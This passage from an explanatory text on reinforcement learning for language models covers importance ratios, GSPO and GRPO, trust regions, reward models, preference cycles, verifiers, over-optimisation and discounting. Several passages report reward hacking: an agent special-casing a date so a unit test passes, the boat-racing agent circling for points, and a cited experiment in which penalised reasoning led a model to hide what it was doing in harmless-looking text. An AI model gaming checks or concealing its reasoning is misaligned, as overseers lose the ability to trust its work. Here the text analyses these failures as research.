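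For a whole response, the correct ratio is the product of the token ratios ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on up to the last token, T. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show how ordinary token-level training relates to this product. They write each token ratio as 1 + δₜ, where δₜ is small, and multiply out:

ρ₁ρ₂ … ρ_T = 1 + Σₜ δₜ + terms such as δ₁δ₂

Dropping every term that multiplies two or more of the δs leaves 1 + Σₜ δₜ, the first-order approximation. The gradient of a ratio is the ratio times the gradient of its log-probability, so the approximate and exact gradients for a response with reward R are

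approximate: R · Σₜ ρₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

exact: R · ( ρ₁ρ₂ … ρ_T ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

The token-level rule is an approximation when training is off-policy. It weights each token by its own importance ratio, while the exact rule weights every token by the product of the ratios for the whole response. On-policy, every ratio is 1, so the two rules agree, as in the earlier proof.

Small differences add up quickly over a long response. Suppose every token has a ratio of 1.001:

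| Tokens | Exact ratio of the response | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 10,000 | About 21,900 | 11 |

At 1,000 tokens, the exact gradient gives each token a weight of 2.72, while the token-level rule gives it 1.001. In real responses, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. But an update that rewards a response tends to raise the probabilities of many of its tokens, so the example is plausible.

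The exact ratio is rarely practical, because a single response with a weight of 21,900 would outweigh the rest of the batch. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the approximation and try to keep the two policies close.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the error. The true improvement in expected reward equals the first-order estimate minus

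Δ = E( R · Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂ … ρ_T) )

where the average is over samples from the older policy. Each term multiplies one token's deviation by the change in the rest of the response, so the error is zero if only one token's ratio differs from 1. For the 1,000-token response with a reward of 1, the sum comes to −0.72, the gap between 2 and 2.72.

In reinforcement-learning terms, a token's ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose the action, but not for how likely it is to reach the state. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that an off-policy gradient needs both corrections. In the example, the current policy is 1.65 times as likely as the old one to write the first 500 tokens, but the ratio of token 501 is still only 1.001. PPO also omits the state correction in robotics and games, but the omission is more serious for language models because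 their episodes are long.

### Testing the approximation

Zheng and colleagues tested their account on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, in runs totaling hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The model solved competition mathematics problems and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They deliberately generated responses at lower numerical precision than they used for training, which made the mismatch large.

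With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with token-level importance ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. Removing the correction for the mismatch made training collapse quickly and sharply reduced entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the final scores.

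With several updates per batch, training collapsed early unless the researchers used both clipping and Routing Replay. Routing Replay records which experts the old policy used for each token and makes the training program use the same ones. Replaying the experts chosen by the training program worked better with two updates per batch, while replaying those chosen by the generating program worked better with four or eight. A drawback of replay is that it trains the model with experts that the current router might not pick.

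These results fit the theory, since the methods that prevented collapse were the ones that keep the ratios near 1. But the results do not show that the dropped terms caused the collapses. For example, leaving out the mismatch correction would bias the gradient even if every response were one token long.

### One ratio per token or per response

Five months earlier, the same team at Alibaba had argued against token-level ratios in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which called GRPO's objective "ill-posed". They reasoned that importance ratios rely on averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token from each next-token distribution. They also argued that the ratio should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole response.

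The point about sample size seems to me a weak argument against tokens in particular, because each response is also a single sample, and both approaches average across the batch.

Their alternative, GSPO, gives a response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

s = ( ρ₁ρ₂ … ρ_T )^(1/T)

If s leaves the permitted range in the direction that the advantage favours, GSPO clips the whole response, which then contributes nothing to the gradient. GRPO clips each token separately. In the team's experiments, the permitted range was 0.9997 to 1.0004 for s in GSPO and 0.8 to 1.27 for each token ratio in GRPO. The table applies these limits to two invented responses of 1,000 tokens, both with a positive advantage.

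| Token ratios | Exact ratio | GSPO's ratio | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.001 | 2.72 | 1.001 | Keeps every token | Clips the whole response |
| One 1.4, the rest 1 | 1.4 | 1.0003 | Clips one token | Keeps every token |

GSPO thus reacts to a small drift across the whole response, while GRPO reacts to a large change at a single token. Neither uses the exact ratio for the whole response as a weight. Taking the 1,000th root keeps GSPO's ratio manageable but loses the correction that the full product would provide, so "response-level importance sampling" is only a loose description of GSPO.

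The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with both GSPO and GRPO, making four updates per batch. GSPO scored higher in mathematics and programming for the same amount of computation, even though it clipped roughly a hundred times the share of tokens. GSPO also trained the mixture-of-experts model without Routing Replay, which GRPO needed. After a single update, about 10 per cent of the experts active for a given response had changed. This made the ratios for individual tokens swing widely, while the average over the whole response moved much less.

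GSPO may perform better because of its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a version of GSPO with importance weights to one with only the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The test was preliminary, but the result is plausible because GSPO's weights are so close to 1 that they can hardly affect the gradient.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* notes that clipping whole responses wastes data because it also discards tokens whose probabilities have barely changed. When a response isn't clipped, the average can hide a large change in the probabilities of a few tokens. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a single ratio obscures differences in credit between tokens. That objection applies less to GSPO-token, a variant in the original GSPO paper that keeps the shared ratio but allows each token its own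 advantage. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a unit between the token and the response, dividing the text into segments based on entropy.

Developers have not settled on one unit. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for every stage of its agent training because token ratios are noisy over long episodes. The Alibaba team returned to clipping individual tokens in its December experiments and reported that it worked decently.

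### How far the policy has moved

Clipping is meant to keep the new policy inside a trust region, the range around the old policy in which the first-order approximation is reliable. Qi and colleagues argue that a token's ratio is a poor measure of whether the policy is still inside that region. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens, but the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO doesn't clip it.

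The DPPO method limits how much probability moves, rather than the ratio of new to old probability. In its simplest form, it compares the sampled token's old and new probabilities and blocks an update that would widen the gap between them beyond a threshold.

Qi and colleagues tested DPPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,460 problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100 per cent on them. DPPO came close, while methods without a trust region collapsed despite very small learning rates. The clipping rule from Zheng and colleagues' December paper, which measures change from the probabilities recomputed by the training program, also collapsed, as did DPPO when it used those recomputed probabilities. Qi and colleagues conclude that the trust region should be centred on the probabilities from the program that generated the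 samples.

To find the updates responsible for the instability, they took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. Blocking these updates, which made up no more than 0.5 per cent of the total, was enough to stabilise training. In this small model, a few large changes in token probability did more damage than the kind of slow drift in the 1,000-token example.

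Li and colleagues return to the whole response. They bound the error of the first-order approximation for 4,096 tokens, assuming that the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 0.0001 at any token. The classical bound, which grows with the square of the length, is 1,677, which is too large to be informative when rewards are between 0 and 1. Their improved bound is 8.2 under comparable assumptions, which is still too loose to guarantee that an update helps.

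Their algorithm discards an entire response if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, this kept training stable while PPO's token-level clipping made it less stable. The threshold was 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the calculation, so the bound does not explain the result. The guarantee also requires the limit to hold for every text the model could reach, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the algorithm would then have nothing to discard.

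Longer responses are more likely to contain at least one token over the threshold. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, the algorithm would discard about 10 per cent of 1,000-token responses and 63 per cent of 10,000-token ones. Training would then favour short reasoning for a reason unrelated to its quality. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

### Turns as actions

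The turn is a natural choice of action for agents, because tools and users add text only between turns. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes this view, treating a single-turn task as a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task as an MDP with real transitions.

Methods that combine a group average with PPO-style clipping can lose their convergence guarantees when there are several turns. The group average estimates the value of the starting state, and later states can have very different values. Suppose the coding agent succeeds in half of its attempts overall, but in 90 per cent of those in which it has already found the faulty line. A successful edit from that point gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although it could raise the chance of success by at most 0.1. Such errors cancel out on average in the plain on-policy gradient, but clipping prevents them from cancelling fully.

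SeeUPO treats each turn as a separate bandit problem handled by its own imaginary agent, and it updates the last turn first. Each earlier turn's update can then account for the improvements already made to later turns. In the coding task, it would first improve the decision to submit, then the second test run, then the edit, and so on back to the start.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, AppWorld and BFCL v4. With SeeUPO, the model succeeded in 60.8 per cent of attempts on average, a relative gain of 43 to 55 per cent over the other algorithms. Updating the turns in reverse order worked better than the other orders they tried. The theory guarantees convergence to the best policy, but it assumes that a separate agent writes each turn. In practice the same network writes every turn, so an update aimed at the last turn can also change the earlier ones.

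### Learned latent actions

The action could also be a latent code that never appears in the text. For example, a model could choose one of 64 learned codes, which a decoder then turns into a sentence. There are far fewer codes than tokens in the vocabulary. If training changes only the choice of code, the decoder becomes part of the environment, and the transitions are random because the same code can produce different sentences.

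In this set-up, an action is no longer equivalent to its tokens. If two codes each have probability 0.5 and produce a certain sentence with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, the sentence has probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The logarithm of that sum does not split into one term for the code and one for the text. An algorithm that rewards the code and an algorithm that rewards the sentence can therefore make different updates from the same sample, even when the sample is fully on-policy.

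## Reward: preference models, verifiers and judges

In a Markov decision process, the reward function is given as part of the problem, as the points were in the thermostat example. Yang and colleagues observe that the way a language model generates text determines its states, actions and transitions, but someone has to design the reward. Developers can fit a reward model to human preferences, write a verifier, or use another language model as a judge. Each supplies a number, which is all the policy gradient needs, but the numbers mean different things.

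### From comparisons to scores

To collect preferences, developers show annotators a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a score r(x, y) and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P( y preferred to y′ ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−d ), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

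This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Training raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the annotators' choices. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The strength is 0.27 if the preferred response is already ahead by 1 and 0.73 if it is behind by 1, so the comparisons the model gets wrong have the most influence.

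The formula also predicts preferences between responses that nobody compared. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time. A's score must then be 1 above B's, and B's must be 2 above C's. A is therefore 3 above C, which means annotators should prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 80 per cent, no scores fit all three pairs, and training produces a compromise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that the fitted scores then depend on which policy wrote the responses, because the policy determines how often each pair appears in the data.

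### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same amount c(x) to every score r(x, y) for a prompt x changes no prediction, because the amount cancels in the difference between two scores. For example, scores of −5 and −6 for two responses mean the same as scores of 9 and 8. The annotators' comparisons don't determine the level of the scores, so a score of zero has no meaning, and a higher score on one prompt than on another is no evidence of a better response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets the level by shifting each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averages zero.

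The undetermined amount does not affect which policy is best, since the policy has no influence over which prompts it receives, but it can make training noisier. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 9, 8 and 7, and the baseline is 1, an average over all prompts. The weights are +8, +7 and +6, so training on any of the three raises its probability, even the worst one. If the baseline is the prompt's own average of 8, the weights are +1, 0 and −1. Scores of −5, −6 and −7 would give the same weights when their own average is subtracted. GRPO and RLOO subtract such a per-prompt average, so the undetermined amount cancels exactly. PPO's critic can learn this amount as part of the value of the prompt, so it cancels approximately.

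GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences between rewards, even though the Bradley–Terry model determines that size. With two responses per prompt, a reward gap of 0.1 (a 52 per cent preference) and a gap of 3 (a 95 per cent preference) both produce advantages of +1 and −1.

Comparing reward scores across prompts is still unreliable outside the training algorithm. A developer who keeps every response that scores above 2, or who looks for the prompts with the lowest average scores, is relying on absolute score levels that the annotators never supplied.

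### Preferences that form a cycle

Bradley–Terry scores can be a poor fit and still put the responses in the right order. In some groups of people, even the order does not exist. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use an example known as the Condorcet paradox:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
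|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Each annotator ranks the three responses consistently, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

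Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a scalar score can match all the majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also estimate that, with three responses, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast.

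That second result assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random from a distribution in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. It also counts any cycle among the responses, even one among three bad answers. In another of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, so the best response is clear. The theorem rules out a perfect reward model but does not measure how far a real one falls short.

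Language models that act as judges can produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistent preferences of this kind in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, generally more when the compared models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced more of them, and the researchers suspect that it could not tell the responses apart and fell back on biases. If so, these cycles are measurement errors, unlike the one in the table, which reflects a real disagreement between people.

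### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues respond to cycles by giving up the score. They train a preference model that reads two responses together and outputs the probability that a random person would prefer the first. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P( π preferred to π′ )

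This describes a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. For the cycle in the table, the solution is to give each response one third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, this policy wins half of the comparisons when it also answers A, one third when it answers B and two thirds when it answers C, for an average of one half. It also averages one half against a rival that always answers B or always answers C.

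A reward maximiser behaves differently when the groups are slightly unequal. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, three types of people and a similar cycle. If the first type is 31.3 per cent of the population and the others are 34.3 per cent each, the first response has the highest Bradley–Terry score, so the reward maximiser always gives it. If the first type is 35.3 per cent and the others are 32.3 per cent each, it always gives the second response. The Nash solution stays close to one third for each response in both cases. In practice, a KL penalty would stop the reward maximiser from switching so completely.

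The Nash approach protects minority preferences only when no response beats every other by a majority. Liu and colleagues prove that when one does, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In their example with four responses, the winner beats the others with 53, 52 and 51 per cent, and the equilibrium policy never gives any of the others.

The policy-gradient update still uses a reward. For response y, the reward is P( y preferred to y′ ) − ½, where y′ comes from a rival policy. The rival changes during training, so the reward function is not fixed, and the same response can receive a different reward later.

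The approach requires more computation. Each training step needs a second response from the rival policy. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 runs of the preference model, whereas scoring them with a reward model takes eight. Simple algorithms in which a policy plays against itself can also circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. To prevent this, Munos and colleagues use a rival that blends the current policy with the reference model. They prove convergence for a simplified setting in which the policy is a table of probabilities.

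Munos and colleagues tested the Nash method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash version to an RLHF model 59.8 per cent of the time, while plain self-play did about as well as RLHF. They caution that the comparison does not show that either approach is better, because the two used different learned models and they did not tune the settings.

### Verifiers, judges and process rewards

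Verifiers avoid disagreements between annotators by checking what a program can decide. Judges extend scoring to tasks with no answer key, and process rewards extend it to the steps before the answer.

| Source of reward | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The choice annotators would probably make between responses to the same prompt | Scores are unreliable for responses unlike those in the comparisons |
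| Answer matching | Whether the final answer equals the stored one | Accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, or rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | What the code does on the tested inputs | Accepts code that works only on those inputs |
| Format check | Whether a required pattern is present | Accepts a well-formatted response with worthless content |
| Judge with a rubric | Which listed criteria a language model considers met | Tends to favour long responses, can depend on their order, and makes factual errors |
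| Process reward | The quality of each reasoning step | Accepts padding with easy steps, or relies on poor step labels |

Unlike a reward model's score, a verifier's score has a fixed meaning, with 1 meaning that the response passed. How reliably a pass indicates a correct response depends on the check. In the earlier coding task, where a program rejects 29 February, an agent could add a line that accepts only 29 February 2024. The program would then pass a test of that date but still reject 29 February 2028. If this is the only one of eight attempts to pass, GRPO gives it the largest weight possible in a group of that size. The hidden tests in the example make this trick harder but do not rule it out, since they also cover a limited number of dates.

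A judge can score responses to medical questions or requests for advice, where no program can check the answer. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common set-up. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge answers true or false for each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for naming a drug interaction, and takes away 4 for inventing a dosage. A response that advises urgent care but invents a dosage gets (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Without the invented dosage, it would get 5/8 = 0.625. Anything the rubric leaves out, such as a wrong diagnosis, does not affect the score.

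The judge in these experiments was a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The method also used the judge's internal gradients to divide its score among the tokens, which is a form of credit assignment. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, this method scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, against 65.9 for ordinary GRPO. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, did the final grading, which reduces the risk that the gain came from exploiting the training judge. But Qwen3-30B also graded against rubrics, so the result would not detect a flaw in the rubrics or a fault that both graders shared.

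Process rewards score each step of a solution. Developers can pay people to label the steps, or estimate a step's quality by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. According to Yang and colleagues' survey, these automatic labels are often worse than human ones. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer if the model later corrects itself.

Summing the step scores rewards padding. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a sum of 2.0. Adding three trivial but correct steps at 0.9 each raises the sum to 4.7 without fixing the bad step. The survey describes a remedy that replaces the sum with the minimum of the scores from each step onward. The bad step then keeps the solution's value at 0.2, however much padding the model adds.

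Scoring a model's written reasoning carries another risk. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which light pressure on the reasoning could improve performance, but heavy penalties for undesirable reasoning led the model to write harmless-looking text that hid what it was doing. More generally, they argue that every component added to a reward gives the policy another thing to exploit.

### Over-optimisation

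A reward model is a proxy for the annotators' preferences. Training raises the proxy score, but at some point the responses may stop improving or get worse even as the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw in the reward model.

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require fresh human judgements throughout training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

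The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d( α − βd )

reinforcement learning: R = d( α − β log d )

α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy eat it up. For instance, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back at zero when d = 5. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise noticeably more than the 1.2-billion one.

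Part of the gap between the two scores comes from selection. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score favours both good responses and those the proxy overrates. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score. The gold score would then keep rising indefinitely, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the fall in the gold score must have another cause, such as a different kind of noise or responses so unusual that the proxy's learned patterns no longer hold for them.

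The same pattern appears in methods that use the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

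*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale to find out how much additional data helps. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the paper reports the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), which is very slow. If the formula held beyond that range, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

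The slow growth is more certain than its exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent, but under log M the second gain would take only 150 million comparisons. Growth proportional to √M or M fitted much worse. The trend was still slow when added noise flipped a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

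gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The limit reflects how far the best of that many random draws is likely to lie above the average. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons can support a divergence of up to log(6,001) = 8.7, and 600 comparisons can support up to 2.6. Moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. This explains why gains level off, but the gold score falls only if the proxy also overrates the responses it scores highly.

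The 2026 experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and did not train one, so it is still unclear how closely the data formula applies to PPO or GRPO. Both gold-model studies used learned reward models, so their curves cannot be assumed to hold for verifiers, whose errors come from gaps in a fixed check, or for judges with rubrics, which did not learn from M comparisons. The same experimental design would work for both. Tests that are never used in training could provide the gold score for a code verifier, and a panel of experts could provide it for a judge.

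None of this is a failure of the reinforcement learning algorithm. While the reward model stays frozen, it defines an ordinary reward function, and a policy with a high proxy score and a low gold score is a good solution to the problem as the developer wrote it down. (Whether the model itself comes to pursue reward is a separate question.)

In Go, the gold score and the proxy are the same because the rules define winning. A program that wins with moves no expert would choose has played well, which is why AlphaGo's "Move 37" against a human champion is admired. Further training on the win rate can make the program worse at winning only through ordinary faults in learning. Answer matching comes close to this in a mathematics competition, where only the final answer counts, but it becomes a proxy if the developer wants sound proofs.

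A game's built-in score can also be a proxy. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the researchers wanted the agent to race, but it earned points for collecting items along the course. The agent learned to circle a small area and collect the same items repeatedly without finishing the race.

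## Return and discounting: what is added up and maximised

The return from step t is the sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In most language-model training, every reward is zero except the final score R, so with γ = 1 the return from every token is R. The thermostat's return, by contrast, is lower at noon than at dawn because fewer minutes of reward remain to be added up.

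### The KL penalty as a reward on every token

RLHF is the main exception, because many implementations charge the KL penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate, which compares the log-probability of each sampled token under the policy and under the reference model. As a reward, it is

−β · ( log π(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) )

where β is the charge rate and the difference in brackets is the log-ratio. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

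Suppose the score is 2.0, β is 0.1 and the log-ratios add up to 5 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The policy is then e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the reference model to write this response. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the return is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The table shows this calculation token by token for an invented five-token response.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Return from this token on |
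|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.15 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.12 | 1.80 |
| 5 (end) | 0.8 | 2.00 − 0.08 | 1.92 |

The second token earns a small bonus because the policy was less likely than the reference model to choose it. The penalty here is therefore negative, which a true KL divergence can never be. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a true KL divergence averages over every possible next token, while this penalty uses only the sampled one.

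Unlike an ordinary MDP reward, the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the same token in the same state can earn a different reward after an update. The policy-gradient rule still gives the right average update if it treats each penalty as a fixed number, because the term this leaves out is the average gradient of the log-probability, which is zero.

Developers can instead put the penalty in the loss function, as Wolfe says the original GRPO did. The return from every token is then the final score again.

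### Why the discount factor is usually 1

Control problems often need a discount because they may never end. If one thermostat earns a point every minute and another earns a point every hour, and both run forever, both have an infinite return, so we cannot rank them by return. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the first has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the second about 2. A language model's response ends at the end token or the length limit, so its return is finite without a discount. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers have rarely tried other values.

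A discount that seems mild in a game can reduce the reward for a long response to almost nothing. The table gives the factor by which discounting with γ multiplies a final reward when it is valued at the start of the response.

| γ | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

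Discounting makes a long correct response worth less than a short one and weakens the signal for early tokens within each response. If a correct 1,000-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.999, the return is 0.37 from the first token and 1 from the last, although the first tokens may have determined the method. With γ = 0, each token's return would be only its own reward, as in some forms of distillation.

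The preference for short responses can change which policy is best. In the running example, the careful method succeeds with probability 0.8 and the guess with probability 0.2. Suppose the careful method takes 3,000 tokens and the guess takes 100. With γ = 0.999, the careful method is worth 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the guess is worth 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, so training would teach the model to guess. The careful method is worth more only if γ is above about 0.9995.

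### Discounting to shorten reasoning

A preference for short responses can be useful, since every reasoning token costs time and money. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use the discount for this purpose. For γ close to 1, they show that the discounted objective is approximately

p · ( 1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1) )

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful response. As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks until it matters only between policies with equal p. They call on an idea from the 1960s, Blackwell optimality, which describes a policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. They prove that such a policy has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies that share this rate, the shortest successful responses.

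How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. If the guess in the running example succeeded with probability 0.78 instead of 0.2, γ would have to exceed about 0.99999 for the careful method to have the higher return. The theorem also doesn't show that short reasoning is as accurate as long reasoning. If another thousand tokens always improved accuracy a little, the most accurate policy would reason at length, and the Blackwell-optimal policy would reason for just as long.

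In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiply the correctness reward by γ to the power of the number of reasoning tokens (excluding the final answer). Every token in the response receives the same discounted reward, so early tokens don't get a weaker signal than late ones. A separate reward for correct formatting is not discounted. When the researchers discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes shortened its responses by leaving out formatting tags or dropping zeros from long numbers.

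They trained with GRPO. They added a KL penalty towards a reference model, which they updated during training, because a policy that shortens its answers too fast can lose its ability to reason. Where needed, they sampled more responses in the discounted runs so that the discounted and undiscounted models trained on similar amounts of text.

| Test and model | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Change in length |
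|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | −22% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | −13% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | −22% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | −22% |

None of these changes in accuracy is significant. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, gave responses 14 to 43 per cent shorter on four harder tests. Their accuracy rose on three and fell slightly on the fourth. Accuracy held steady partly because Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training. When they varied γ for a smaller model, stronger discounts reliably shortened its responses but could make it less accurate. The responses in the table averaged fewer than 500 tokens even without the discount, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

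GRPO removes the size of the differences between rewards, so it can also make length more than a tie-breaker. In a group of two correct responses with 100 and 200 reasoning tokens, γ = 0.9999 gives rewards of 0.990 and 0.980, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the second response had been wrong. Moving γ closer to 1 would hardly change these advantages.

In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) build the preference for speed into the reward. In their model, every step from the first correct solution to the end of the token budget earns 1 point. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution at token 100 earns 901 points and one at token 600 earns 401. The return now adds up rewards from many steps, but it no longer measures accuracy. A policy that succeeds half the time, at token 100, averages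 about 450 points, which is more than the average of about 361 for a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, at token 600.

### Gamma and lambda

PPO usually comes with a second factor between 0 and 1, λ (lambda), which is easy to confuse with the discount. It belongs to generalised advantage estimation, a way of combining the critic's estimates V with the observed rewards:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … , where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

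Changing the discount γ can change which policy is best because γ is part of the problem, whereas λ is part of the estimate and determines how far the algorithm relies on the critic. A developer can therefore use λ = 0.95 with γ = 1 and still have an undiscounted objective. In the running example, an accurate critic gives the prompt a value of 0.5 and the state after the careful first token a value of 0.8. With λ = 0, that token's estimated advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With λ = 1, it is the final reward minus 0.5, which is +0.5 when the answer is right and −0.5 when it is wrong. The average is still 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the individual estimates are noisier. If the critic is inaccurate, a low λ passes its errors on to the policy.

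### The objective that GRPO maximises

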